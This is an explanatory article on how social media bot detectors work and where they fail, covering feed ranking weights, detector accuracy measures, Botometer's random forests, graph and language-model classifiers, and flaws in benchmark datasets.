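# Detecting Social Media Bots: How the Algorithms Work, Where They Fail, and What That Means for the Spread of Harmful Information

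## What is a social media bot, and how can it spread harmful information?

A social media bot, or social bot, is a social network account controlled wholly or partly by software. The software can post, repost, like, follow and reply at any hour, from thousands of accounts at once. Some bots identify themselves as bots and do useful work, such as posting earthquake warnings or news headlines. Others pose as people, and their operators have used them to advertise products, run frauds, make public figures look popular and push false stories around elections. Computer scientists have studied the problem since about 2010, mainly by building bot detectors, algorithms that estimate whether software is behind an account. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that most of this work concerns Twitter, now X, because Twitter gave researchers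 free access to its data until 2023.

Researchers disagree about how well detectors work and how much bots affect what people see and believe, partly because the word "bot" has several meanings. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) traces the word through several unrelated uses: programs that index web pages, programs that chat, and home computers that criminals have hijacked to send spam. The often-repeated figure that bots produce more than half of all web traffic reflects this confusion, since it mostly counts indexing programs, which have no social media accounts.

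### Bots, cyborgs, sockpuppets and trolls

Cresci and colleagues define social bots as accounts that are "totally or partially automated". Ferrara (2022), in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, uses a narrower definition, in which software must control the account "predominantly or completely". Someone who writes their own posts and lets a scheduling tool publish them overnight runs a bot under the first definition but not the second. Many detectors use the wider definition.

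A cyborg is an account that a person and a program run together. Nobody has settled how much automation makes a person's account a cyborg, or how much human attention makes a bot one. Gorwa and Guilbeault give the example of a news organisation whose account posts automatically while an employee checks it occasionally. They also describe people who volunteered their real profiles for political automation during the 2017 British general election. Cyborgs are hard for detectors to classify because the same account can look like a bot in one period and a person in another. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) covers this problem in its list of bot types.

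A sockpuppet is an account with a false identity, whether a person or software runs it. Gorwa and Guilbeault would reserve the word for accounts that people run manually, and *Thinking Taxonomically about Fake Accounts* (2020) treats manual operation as the traditional meaning. Bots and sockpuppets overlap heavily, since a bot that poses as a person also has a false identity. When a government or company pays staff to run sockpuppets for political ends, journalists usually speak of trolls or troll farms.

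Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is a term from Meta, Facebook's owner, for groups of accounts that act together while hiding who runs them. Under Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, false identities must be central to the operation, and the operators must use adversarial methods to avoid detection or look authentic. An earlier version also required that they mainly seek to manipulate public debate. Neither version mentions automation, so both employees running fake profiles and networks of bots can qualify.

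### Automated, fake and harmful

People often use "bot" to mean all three of these properties at once, as do some academic definitions. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2017) criticises definitions that require a social bot to belong to an "adversary". Three cases show that these properties don't always occur together.

An account that posts the weather forecast every morning is automated, but it is neither fake nor harmful. First Draft's *The not-so-simple science of social media 'bots'* gives earthquake warnings as a real example of harmless automation. Rules against automation itself can penalize these accounts. Gorwa and Guilbeault describe ImpostorBuster, a bot designed to fight antisemitism on Twitter. Twitter removed it but left up the hateful accounts it targeted.

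Paid trolls run fake, harmful accounts by hand. Their best-known employer is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company outside St Petersburg. According to press reports, it paid hundreds of bloggers to post pro-Russian material under invented names. Even a perfect bot detector would not flag these accounts, because people run them.

A network of automated fake fans that follows a celebrity or politician to inflate their follower count may never post anything false. Any harm it does comes from making that person seem more popular. Real people can also be mistaken for bots. During the 2019 British election campaign, hundreds of commenters on Boris Johnson's Facebook page repeated "brilliant" and "fantastic", some of them inside what looked like broken computer code. A sociologist told First Draft that they were most likely bots. The BBC then found real people behind the accounts, some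 of whom had posted the code as a joke.

Whether information is harmful is a separate question from whether a bot posted it. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard distinction between misinformation, which people share without meaning harm, and disinformation, which someone knows to be false and spreads on purpose. A bot has no intentions, so the distinction depends on its operator's intent. The same false story can start as an operator's disinformation and become misinformation when people who believe it share it.

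### How a feed turns engagement into reach

A bot with no followers that posts a false story reaches almost nobody. To reach more people, the story has to appear in their feeds, the streams of posts that a platform selects and orders for each user. The simplest feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. More commonly, platforms rank posts by engagement, which includes clicks, likes, reposts and replies.

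X has published ranking code, which makes its feed a convenient example. In X's own description, the system gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the platform. A model then predicts the probability that this particular user will like each post, repost it, reply to it and so on. The post's score is a weighted sum of those probabilities:

score = (like weight × chance of a like) + (repost weight × chance of a repost) + (reply weight × chance of a reply) + …

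*X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the weights in August 2026 were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link. Suppose the model gives a user a 10% chance of liking a post, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 1% chance of replying. Those actions add 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.12 to the post's score, so the 1% chance of a reply counts as much as the 10% chance of a like.

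X often changes these weights. In the 2023 code, a reply was worth 27 reposts, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. In August 2026 it was worth five. By about the start of December 2026, the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and a predicted tap on "not interested" was weighted at −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who follows each release of the code. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that people could use published weights to game the system.

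The formula scores a post by how likely the person viewing the feed is to engage with it, not by how many likes it has received, so a thousand bots that like a post do not add 500 points to its score. Their likes can only help indirectly. X's system attaches engagement counts to candidate posts, and if the model predicts more interest in posts that already have high counts, fake engagement will raise a post's score in real users' feeds. People also see the counts and may take a popular post more seriously. A repost can show the post to the reposting account's followers.

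The weighted sum also means that enough quick reactions can make up for a lack of considered ones, which Li (2026) calls engagement fungibility in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* Li argues that misinformation benefits because it draws a larger share of its engagement from instant reactions. These are also the easiest reactions for a bot to supply. Some harmful material does well in such feeds even without bots. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a newest-first feed and found that the ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other side.

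### How bots can exploit the feed

Amplification means raising the number of people who see a message, and bots can do this in several ways. The mechanisms are fairly simple, but studies conflict on how much each one adds to the real audience for false stories.

Early reposting works because a new post has no track record. Twenty reposts in the first minute can make an unknown post look as if it is taking off, but they make no visible difference to a post that already has ten thousand. Ranking rules can counter this. Mick found a rule in X's code, not yet switched on, that would cut a post's score by 70% if it came from an account the user does not follow and drew more than seven reposts per hundred likes. Bots that only repost would tend to push a post over that limit.

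Bots can also mention influential users, such as journalists or politicians, in a post or reply so that the platform notifies them. Most of these mentions are presumably ignored, but a single repost from the person mentioned puts the story in front of a large human audience under a familiar name, even if the bot has few followers.

Inflated follower counts mainly influence people, who read a large following as a sign that an account is worth hearing. Their effect on ranking is less obvious. Mick reports that on X, brand-new posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers can get an extra trial with strangers, so a larger count does not always help.

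When users follow an event by searching for a hashtag, bots can push real posts out of view by filling the hashtag with junk. This tactic does not depend on ranking by engagement. Gorwa and Guilbeault describe a campaign of this kind in Russia in 2011, when bots clogged the hashtags that activists were using to discuss an election on Twitter. The junk does not need to be false to keep people from finding the real posts, so checking the truth of individual posts would miss this harm.

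An earlier version of Meta's policy named several of these tactics separately, including "inauthentic distribution" for boosting a post's spread, "inauthentic audience building" for boosting an account's following, and "inauthentic engagement" for faking reactions.

Several kinds of operators run bots. States and their contractors run political campaigns at home and abroad. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers an early-stage Iranian influence operation and a domestic one in Pakistan that made wide use of AI. Marketers use bots to promote brands and influencers, and First Draft describes a shadow economy of firms that sell accounts in bulk, some aged for months or years to give them a believable history. Scammers use bots to spread malicious links or talk up share prices, a practice that led the US Securities and Exchange Commission to warn investors in 2014. Xiong and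 colleagues add ideologically motivated groups, who may be unpaid.

### Judging an account, a message or a campaign

Automation, fakery and harm don't always occur together, so it matters what a detector assesses. First Draft describes three kinds of tool. Botometer, from Indiana University, assesses accounts, using about 1,200 features, or measured properties, of a Twitter profile to estimate whether it belongs to a bot. The IMPED model assesses messages, using the language and timing of tweets to estimate whether their content is of low quality. Cresci's "digital DNA" method looks for campaigns by recording each account's activity as a sequence of actions and searching for other accounts with the same sequence. The reasoning is that one well-made bot can pass for a person, but matching behaviour across fifty accounts is harder to explain.

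The verdicts can differ for the same posts without any of them being wrong. An earthquake bot, for example, is automated, but its messages are fine. First Draft investigated a cluster of accounts pushing the hashtag #takebackcontrol in support of Boris Johnson. The accounts posted in high volume and in odd English, as bots often do, but they belonged to real people organising for their cause. An account-level tool would have been wrong to classify them as bots, but a campaign-level tool would have been right to classify them as coordinated, though coordination alone does not make a campaign inauthentic.

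### How to measure a detector's accuracy

Suppose that 100 accounts include 20 bots, and that a detector flags 24 accounts as bots.

| | Flagged as bot | Passed as human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Humans | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The usual measures all come from these cells.

- Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots: 16 / 24, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of bots that the detector flags: 16 / 20, or 80%.
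- The false positive rate is the share of humans that it flags: 8 / 80, or 10%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × (0.67 × 0.80) / (0.67 + 0.80), or about 0.73. It stays low if either one is low. Flagging all 100 accounts would give perfect recall and an F1 of only 0.33.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of humans that the detector correctly passes: (80% + 90%) / 2, or 85%.

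Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both count the same eight wrongly flagged humans. The detector flags one in ten of all humans, but those humans make up a third of the accounts it flags. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all accounts that are bots (20% in the table), so it drops when bots are rarer even if the detector is no worse. Balanced accuracy is useful because plain accuracy can make a useless detector look good. The detector in the table gets 88 accounts out of 100 right, but one that never flagged anybody would get 80 right, with a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

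Many detectors give each account a bot score, often from 0 to 1, and let the user choose the threshold above which an account counts as a bot. A lower threshold catches more bots but also wrongly flags more humans. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human, if ties count as half. With 20 bots and 80 humans, there are 1,600 pairs, and if the bot has the higher score in 1,440 of them, the AUC is 0.90. A score with no information has an AUC of 0.5. Because the AUC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, a detector with an excellent AUC can still flag far too many humans at the threshold someone actually uses.

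These figures also all depend on the ground truth, the labels that testers take to be correct. Cresci and colleagues warn that the false positive rate will be unfairly high if testers label cyborgs as human while the detector's makers count partly automated accounts as bots. If four of the eight wrongly flagged humans in the table were cyborgs, relabeling them as bots would raise precision from 67% to 83% and lower the false positive rate from 10% to about 5%, even though the detector had flagged the same 24 accounts.

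## How does a bot-detection algorithm decide that an account is a bot?

Most bot detectors use a classifier trained on thousands of accounts that researchers have labelled as bots or humans. The classifier learns which measurable properties, called features, distinguish the two groups. To judge a new account, the detector collects data about it, computes its features and uses them to produce a bot score. If the score passes a threshold, the detector labels the account a bot.

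An invented account can illustrate each step. It is 40 days old, has published 2,000 posts, follows 1,500 accounts, and has 12 followers.

### Collecting data about the account

Platforms hold the most revealing data, such as the network addresses an account logs in from, but they rarely share it. Outside researchers depend on a platform's API, the interface through which programs can request posts and profiles. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, collected each Twitter account's profile, its 200 most recent posts and up to 100 recent posts that mentioned it. These limits sped up collection but left little data for some features. The 200 posts can also cover different lengths of time, from only four days for the invented account to more than six months for someone who posts once a day.

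### Turning the data into features

Varol and colleagues computed 1,150 features from this material. Many of them come from summarizing a list of measurements, such as the times between consecutive posts, with eight statistics, including the mean, the standard deviation and the entropy (how unpredictable the values are). The times between posts therefore produce eight features, and the times between reposts produce eight more.

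Profile features include the account's age, the number of digits in its screen name and whether it still has the default picture. Someone who creates thousands of accounts has little reason to personalise each one, and platforms keep deleting old bots, so many bots are probably new accounts with sparse profiles.

Timing features include posts per day and the gaps between posts. The invented account averages 2,000 / 40 = 50 posts a day, or one every 29 minutes around the clock, which is high but possible for a person. The variation in the gaps is more informative than the average. A person who posts 50 times a day probably does it in bursts, with a long break for sleep, while a simple script may post every half hour all night. The mean gap is about the same for both, but the standard deviation of the script's gaps is close to zero.

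Text features measure how an account writes, not whether its posts are true. They include post length, the variety of words, and the proportions of verbs, nouns and adjectives. A program that fills in templates tends to repeat itself. Sentiment features rate the emotion in the words, such as how happy or agitated they sound.

Follower features compare how many accounts a user follows with how many follow that user. The invented account has a following ratio of 1,500 / 12 = 125. Software can easily follow thousands of accounts, but it can't make people follow back.

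Network features describe who reposts or mentions whom. Varol and colleagues linked each account to the accounts it reposted or mentioned and to those that reposted or mentioned it, then measured how densely these networks were connected and what the linked accounts were like. These features help because accounts tend to interact with similar accounts. Simple bots mostly reposted other simple bots, while people interacted mostly with people.

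Varol and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on each family of features. The profile features alone gave an AUC above 0.9, as did the text features, and every other family gave more than 0.8. The ten best features together reached 0.9, so most of the 1,150 features carry overlapping information.

In the early 2010s, bloggers and marketing firms wrote such clues down as rules instead of training a classifier. One list treated a following ratio of 50 as suspicious and another used 100, so the invented account would break both rules. Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2015), in *Fame for sale*, tested several lists on fake followers that they had bought. The longest had 22 rules and gave an account points for human-looking traits such as having a name, a picture, 50 posts or 30 followers. It classified 2,889 of the 3,351 fake followers as human and only 185 as bots. The rules' makers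 had not checked how much each clue should count, which a classifier learns from labelled examples.

### Where the labels come from

A classifier can only learn the distinction between bots and humans in its training labels, and accounts are hard to label correctly. Operators rarely admit to running bots, and there is no agreed test for what counts as one. Researchers have mainly got their examples by labelling accounts by hand, buying fake accounts or setting traps to catch bots.

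To label an account by hand, a person looks at its page and judges whether it is a bot. Varol and colleagues took 300 accounts from each tenth of their first classifier's score range, so that the 3,000 accounts included many doubtful cases. Four volunteers sorted them into human, bot or undecided, with examples to guide them but no precise rules, and spent about 35 seconds on each account. When two volunteers judged the same account, they agreed 75% of the time, though some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.41, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

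Other annotators have agreed more often. In *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (2017), four undergraduates spent a month classifying accounts with a tool that displayed profiles. They were unanimous on 81% to 96% of accounts, depending on the accounts' popularity. Part of the difference may be that Varol and colleagues deliberately included accounts from the middle of the range, which are harder to classify.

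Researchers who buy fake accounts don't have to guess whether they are fake. For *Fame for sale*, Cresci and colleagues ordered 1,000 followers from each of three online sellers in April 2013, for $19, $14 and $13. Two sellers delivered more than they had promised, and Twitter suspended 155 of the third seller's accounts almost immediately. For the human accounts, the researchers used 469 volunteers who had solved a CAPTCHA and 1,481 Italians who had posted about an election and whose profiles two sociologists had checked. They then dropped fake accounts at random to leave 1,950 of each kind. These labels are more trustworthy than a volunteer's 35-second opinion, but they cover only one kind of fake account, from sellers that anyone could find with a search engine.

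Researchers can trap bots with decoy accounts, or honeypots. Lee, Eoff and Caverlee ran 60 of them on Twitter for seven months and attracted about 36,000 suspected spammers (*Seven Months with the Devils*, 2011). The decoys posted random messages and gave ordinary users no reason to contact them, so any account that contacted them was suspect. Varol and colleagues first trained their classifier on roughly 15,000 bots found this way. Decoys only catch accounts that approach strangers, so they would miss a bot that only reposts its operator's other accounts, and they might catch a human spammer.

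Labels also go out of date. Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, looked at 332 accounts that were labeled human but that their new classifier scored as likely bots. Three-quarters came from the decoy study's data. The researchers inspected 50 of the 332 and found that the human label no longer fit most of them, because the accounts had been inactive for years, had turned to spam or were controlled by other companies' apps. They removed the decoy data from the version they released.

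### How a random forest learns from the labels

Most of this work uses a classifier called a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about an account's features, such as "is the following ratio above 50?" Each answer leads to another question or to a classification.

To choose each question, the training algorithm tries many and keeps the one that best separates bots from humans. A common measure of separation is Gini impurity, which equals 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) for a group in which a share *p* of the accounts are bots. It is 0 when the group contains only one kind of account and 0.5 when bots and humans are evenly mixed.

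Suppose that a tree starts with 50 bots and 50 humans, so the impurity is 0.5. The algorithm tries two questions, again with invented numbers:

| Question | Accounts answering yes | Accounts answering no | Average impurity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the following ratio above 50? | 28 bots, 2 humans | 22 bots, 48 humans | 0.34 |
| Is the account under 90 days old? | 25 bots, 15 humans | 25 bots, 35 humans | 0.48 |

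The average gives larger groups more weight. Splitting on the following ratio lowers the impurity much further, so the algorithm makes that split first. It then repeats the search within each of the two groups.

A single tree built this way tends to overfit to quirks of its training accounts. A random forest reduces this problem by building many trees, each from a different random sample of the accounts, and by limiting each question in a tree to a random selection of features. The trees then make different errors, which partly cancel out when the forest combines their votes.

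Varol and colleagues used a forest of 100 trees and compared it with three other standard algorithms by five-fold cross-validation. They trained each algorithm on four-fifths of the labelled accounts, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had served as the test set. The forest did best, with an AUC of 0.95 on the decoy data.

The invented account now goes through all 100 trees. Many of them test its following ratio, its age or its 50 posts a day, and 83 trees classify it as a bot. The other 17 might rely more on text features that look normal for this account. The raw bot score is the share of trees that classify the account as a bot, so it is 0.83.

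### From a score to a verdict

Few researchers have a strong reason to use the obvious threshold, 0.5. Varol and colleagues tried many thresholds on their labelled accounts and kept the one that classified the most of them correctly. Pew Research Center did much the same with 206 accounts coded by an outside party and found that a Botometer threshold of about 0.43 worked best. *On the Stability of BotHunter Scores* (Ng, Robertson and Carley, 2021) recommends 0.70 for BotHunter, a detector from Carnegie Mellon University.

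The invented account's score is above all of these thresholds. An account with a score of 0.6 is a bot under Pew's threshold and would be human under BotHunter's, although the two tools' scores are not directly comparable. In *Social Bots*, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023) advise researchers to avoid a single arbitrary threshold where they can. They suggest comparing the whole distribution of scores in two groups of accounts or, if a study needs a yes-or-no label, repeating the analysis with several thresholds to see whether the result holds.

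### Botometer

Botometer has been the standard research tool for detecting bots. Indiana University released it in 2014 as Bot or Not?, which *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) describes as the first social bot detector for Twitter with a public interface. Anyone with a Twitter account could type in a username and get a score, and researchers could check accounts in bulk. By 2022, Botometer had handled over half a billion queries, according to *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022).

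The early versions used the method described above, with one random forest and more than a thousand features. They returned the share of trees as the score, and many users misread it as a probability. The third version responded with a calibrated score. The team used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the labelled accounts:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* × raw score + *b*)))

Training sets the constants *a* and *b*. If *a* were 8 and *b* were −4.8, the invented account's raw score of 0.83 would become 0.86, and a raw score of 0.5 would become 0.31. The curve keeps accounts in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUC. The website also began showing scores from 0 to 5, to discourage people from reading them as percentages.

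A calibrated score is still reliable only if bots are as common as they were in the training data. The team therefore added a Complete Automation Probability, which combines the score with an estimate that 15% of Twitter accounts are bots. According to *Botometer V4* (2020), the launch post by the university's research centre, CNetS, the fourth version redefined it as the probability that an account with a given score or higher is automated.

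The fourth version, from September 2020, changed the classifier itself. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues had noticed that human accounts look fairly alike across datasets, while bots differ by type, so a forest trained on some types often misses others. They found that the most informative feature for older spambots, which promote products, was variation in adjective use. For bots that attack or support politicians, it was a measure of emotion in the text, and for fake followers, it was the following ratio. A single forest trained on a mixture of bots has to compromise between these signals, and the types with the most examples have the most influence.

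Their solution was to train one forest on everything and add a specialist forest for each type of bot. Each specialist trains on bots of its own type and an equal number of humans from all the datasets. The public version has six specialists:

- Fake followers.
- Spammers.
- Financial bots, which post about stocks using tags such as $AAPL.
- Astroturf, which covers political bots and hyperactive accounts that trade follows and systematically delete their posts.
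- Self-declared bots, which come from a public directory.
- Other bots, a mixture of the remaining labelled accounts.

Suppose the invented account gets 0.83 from the general forest, 0.94 from the fake-follower specialist, 0.71 from the spammer specialist and less from the rest. Botometer first turns the general forest's score into a score for being human, 1 − 0.83 = 0.17. It then takes the highest number on the list, so the account's score is 0.94 and its most likely type is fake follower. If the general forest's score had been 0.08 instead, the human score would have been 0.92. If no specialist's score had been above that, Botometer would have classed the account as human, with a final score of 0.08.

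This rule pushes likely bots towards 1 and likely humans towards 0. In principle, one overconfident specialist is enough to give a human account a high score, but in the researchers' own tests, precision did not fall as recall rose. The team can also add a specialist for a new type of bot without retraining the others. The released version had an AUC of 0.99 in cross-validation, but that measures performance on accounts like those in its training data, and detectors do worse on unfamiliar ones.

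Botometer's text features assume that an account writes in English. For other languages it offers a second score that leaves those features out.

This version needs each account's recent posts and mentions, and Twitter's limits on data requests made it slow. One API key could check at most 43,200 accounts a day, so a study of a million accounts would take 23 days. The team therefore released BotometerLite alongside it. *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) describes the design, which uses only profile data. Twitter supplied that data about 200 times as fast, which cut the time for a million accounts to under three hours. Twitter also attached a copy of the author's profile to every post, so BotometerLite could score accounts from old collections of posts as they had looked at the time.

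The BotometerLite team also chose its training data more selectively. Some labelled datasets contradict each other so badly that a classifier trained on one does worse than chance on another. The team trained a separate classifier on each combination of eight datasets, and the best one used only five. The simpler model loses some accuracy and does not identify the type of bot.

### What happened to Botometer after 2023

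Botometer always depended on the data Twitter chose to release. In 2019, for example, Twitter stopped providing a field that showed whether an account had location tagging switched on. Botometer lost another 49 of its 1,209 features when Twitter removed time zone and language data. The team could retrain the classifier after such changes, but retraining could not replace the lost data.

In 2023, Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, ended free API access for researchers, and Botometer could no longer fetch an account's posts and score it on request. An employee of PEN America, a writers' organisation, wrote in an opinion piece for The Hill that the new price was up to $42,000 a month for the same data or less.

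Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe) released a replacement called Botometer X in June 2024. According to OSoMe's *botometer* notes, it returns scores that BotometerLite calculated from data collected before June 2023. An account that changed hands after that date keeps its old score, and an account created later has no score. The invented 40-day-old account would not be in the archive. As of June 2026, Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* catalogue entry also listed new scores for users who supply their own data, but few outside researchers can now afford to collect it from X at scale. OSoMe's *Archived Projects* page lists two related tools, BotAmp and BotSlayer, as unavailable.

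The validity of studies that used Botometer before 2023 still depends on the accuracy of the version they used, and scores from different versions are usually not comparable.

### Learning from an account's neighbours

Botometer's network features summarise an account's surroundings in a fixed set of statistics that people designed. A graph neural network instead learns which information about those surroundings to use. It represents accounts as points in a network and relations such as following as links between them.

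Each account starts with a list of numbers that describes its profile and posts. In each layer of the network, the algorithm updates that list by combining it with the average of its neighbours' lists. With separate treatment for accounts that a user follows and accounts that follow the user, one layer looks like this:

new list = *f*(*W₀* × own list + *W₁* × average of followed accounts + *W₂* × average of followers)

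The network learns the weights *W₀*, *W₁* and *W₂* from labelled accounts, and *f* is a simple function that lets it learn more than weighted sums. After one layer, an account's list contains information about its neighbours, and after two, it also contains information about their neighbours. A final step turns the list into a bot score.

To simplify, suppose each list is a single number for how bot-like an account looks, and the network gives equal weight to an account's own number and the average for the accounts it follows. An account with a careful profile might start at 0.3. If it follows five accounts with numbers of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, their average is 0.72, and the account's own number rises to 0.51. A detector that looked only at the profile would have labeled the account human.

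The method works best when bots connect to other bots, which Varol and colleagues found that simple bots often do. It can misclassify accounts when bots mostly follow real people, or when many bots follow a real person. Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trace how researchers have refined the method in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*. BotRGCN learns separate weights for different kinds of relation. RGT captures differences between relations in more detail using a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Later designs also learn from links between unlike accounts, which can help them recognize a bot connected mostly to humans.

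The extra information is slow to collect because the detector needs to know who is connected to whom and also needs data about the neighbours themselves. The invented account has 1,512 neighbours, not counting overlaps. At Twitter's old limit of 43,200 accounts a day, a single key could have fetched the recent posts of only about 28 such accounts and their neighbours, so researchers would have had to use a sample.

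### Asking a language model

A large language model can read an account's profile and posts directly, without anyone first deciding which features to compute. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Does the Bot Say?* with Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT.

They wrote several kinds of prompt. One listed the account's profile data as text, such as its age and follower count. Another contained one of the account's posts and the most similar posts from a labelled collection. The model judged each post separately, and a majority vote decided whether the account was a bot. Others combined the profile with the posts, or added descriptions of the account's followers and the accounts it followed. The prompts also included examples with the correct answers, 16 by default. A majority vote across the different prompts decided the final verdict.

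Language models did poorly at detecting bots without further training. On TwiBot-20, a standard set of labelled Twitter accounts, ChatGPT was right 77% of the time from profile data alone but only 57% from posts alone, which suggests that profile data was a more reliable clue than the text. The models are from 2023 or earlier, so a current one might do better.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on 1,000 accounts labelled as bots or humans. The combined verdict was right for 90% of accounts on TwiBot-20. On TwiBot-22, a larger and harder collection, its F1 was 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the best earlier detector. The competing detectors had trained on about 8,000 labelled accounts for TwiBot-20 and 700,000 for TwiBot-22. Needing fewer labels helps because good ones are scarce, but running the model takes far more computation than running a random forest. An account with 200 posts needs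 200 queries for the post-by-post step alone.

Qiao and colleagues instead use language models to put accounts from different datasets into the same form. A template turns the profile into sentences and writes "unavailable" or "unknown" where a field is missing. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 then summarises the account's posts by theme, sentiment, emotion, style and purpose. A second language model, tuned on labelled accounts, converts the combined text into a list of numbers, which a classifier uses to decide whether the account is a bot. If the data includes relations between accounts, a graph neural network processes the numbers before they reach the classifier.

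Earlier classifiers expect a fixed set of fields, so they may need retraining if one becomes unavailable, as Botometer's team found. A detector that reads text can still run when fields are missing, although it has less information. Qiao and colleagues also train their text-based detector on 13 datasets at once and penalise it for retaining clues about which dataset an account came from, so that it relies on differences between bots and humans that hold across all of them.

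## Do detectors work on accounts they were not trained on?

Bot detectors usually do much worse on accounts they were not trained on. Most of their published scores, including Botometer's AUC of 0.99, come from accounts that resemble the training data. Someone who runs a detector on accounts posting about a new election can't assume that those accounts do. When researchers have tested detectors on datasets from elsewhere, many have done little better than guessing, in large part because of the datasets themselves.

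In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) examined eleven public Twitter datasets that researchers use to train and test detectors. According to Walsh's *Study finds bot detection software isn't as accurate as it seems*, they originally wanted to study how harmful information spreads and needed to remove the bots first. They downloaded a labelled dataset from Indiana University's repository, ran an off-the-shelf classifier and immediately got 99% accuracy. "We assumed we'd done something wrong," Schutzman said. A second dataset gave much the same result.

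### Separating bots from humans with one question

To find out why the task was so easy, Hays and colleagues trained very small decision trees, which classify each account using at most four yes-or-no questions. They gave each tree only the kinds of features used by the best published model for the same dataset. On seven of the ten datasets with a published result for comparison, the tree's accuracy was within five percentage points of the best model's.

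The most striking case is cresci-2017, a widely used dataset with 3,474 humans and 10,894 bots. The best model for it, a deep neural network that reads the accounts' posts, makes almost no mistakes, but a single yes-or-no question reaches an accuracy of 0.98. At least two questions work about that well, and one is whether the account has tweeted the word "earthquake". The accounts that had were human, because the human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, whose software looked for people tweeting about earthquakes and sent them a question. The researchers counted an account as genuine if it answered. The bots came from other places, such as spam campaigns and sellers of fake followers.

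Asking whether an account has tweeted about an earthquake helps find bots only among accounts that researchers collected in this particular way. It is useless for other accounts, because most people have never tweeted about an earthquake.

On TwiBot-20, a newer and more varied dataset, a rule that checks only whether Twitter had verified the account reaches an accuracy of 0.82, within 0.05 of the best model. Data collection started from well-known, verified users and followed their connections, which probably brought in many other verified users. *TwiBot-20* (2021) automatically labelled verified accounts as human and gave the accounts that needed human judgement to five annotators, at least four of whom had to agree. Accounts without that agreement were left out, so the dataset kept every verified account but lost some of the doubtful unverified ones.

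The decoy dataset from 2011 has a similar flaw. Two questions are enough to classify its accounts with an accuracy of 0.91, and an account's opening date matters a lot. Twitter and its users got rid of spam accounts quickly, so few of those that approached the decoys were more than a month old when the study began. A rule based on one study's dates can't carry over to accounts opened years later, though young accounts may well be more suspicious in general.

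The trees trailed the best detector by the most on rtbust-2019, where they reached 0.71 and it reached 0.93. The researchers who built that dataset had identified bots by the suspicious timing of their reposts, and the best detector used the time between reposts. Hays and colleagues did not have the timing data, and they suspect a simple rule would have done much better with it.

These results could mean that bots are easy to recognise, or that the datasets are much simpler than the real problem. If bots are easy to recognise, a classifier trained on one dataset should also do well on the others.

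### Training on some datasets and testing on others

Hays and colleagues trained a random forest of 100 trees on each dataset and tested it on every other one. They first used only four features that nearly all the datasets include: the numbers of followers, followed accounts, posts and lists the account appears on. Most of the forests had a balanced accuracy of around 0.5 on the other datasets, which is no better than guessing. The results were similar when they used every feature that each pair of datasets shared.

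On some pairs of training and test datasets, classifiers did clearly worse than guessing. This can happen when a real pattern in the training data is reversed in the test data. For example, if the bots in one dataset post constantly and the humans rarely do, the classifier learns to flag busy accounts. It will then misclassify most accounts in a dataset of silent fake followers and people who post often.

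In the other test, they trained a forest on all the datasets but one and tested it on the one left out. This is closer to how people build a general-purpose detector, since most tools combine several datasets. The table gives the balanced accuracy on accounts from the training datasets and on accounts from the dataset left out.

| Dataset left out | What it contains | Familiar datasets | Dataset left out |
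|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | Spam bots, fake followers and earthquake tweeters | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| cresci-2015 | Purchased fake followers and checked humans | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| midterm-2018 | Accounts tweeting about the 2018 US midterms | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| yang-2013 | Accounts that did or did not post malicious links | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| caverlee-2011 | Spam accounts caught by decoys, and humans | 0.71 | 0.57 |
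| feedback-2019 | Accounts that Botometer users reported as misjudged | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| stock-2018 | Accounts tweeting about stocks | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| TwiBot-20 | Accounts connected to well-known users | 0.78 | 0.55 |
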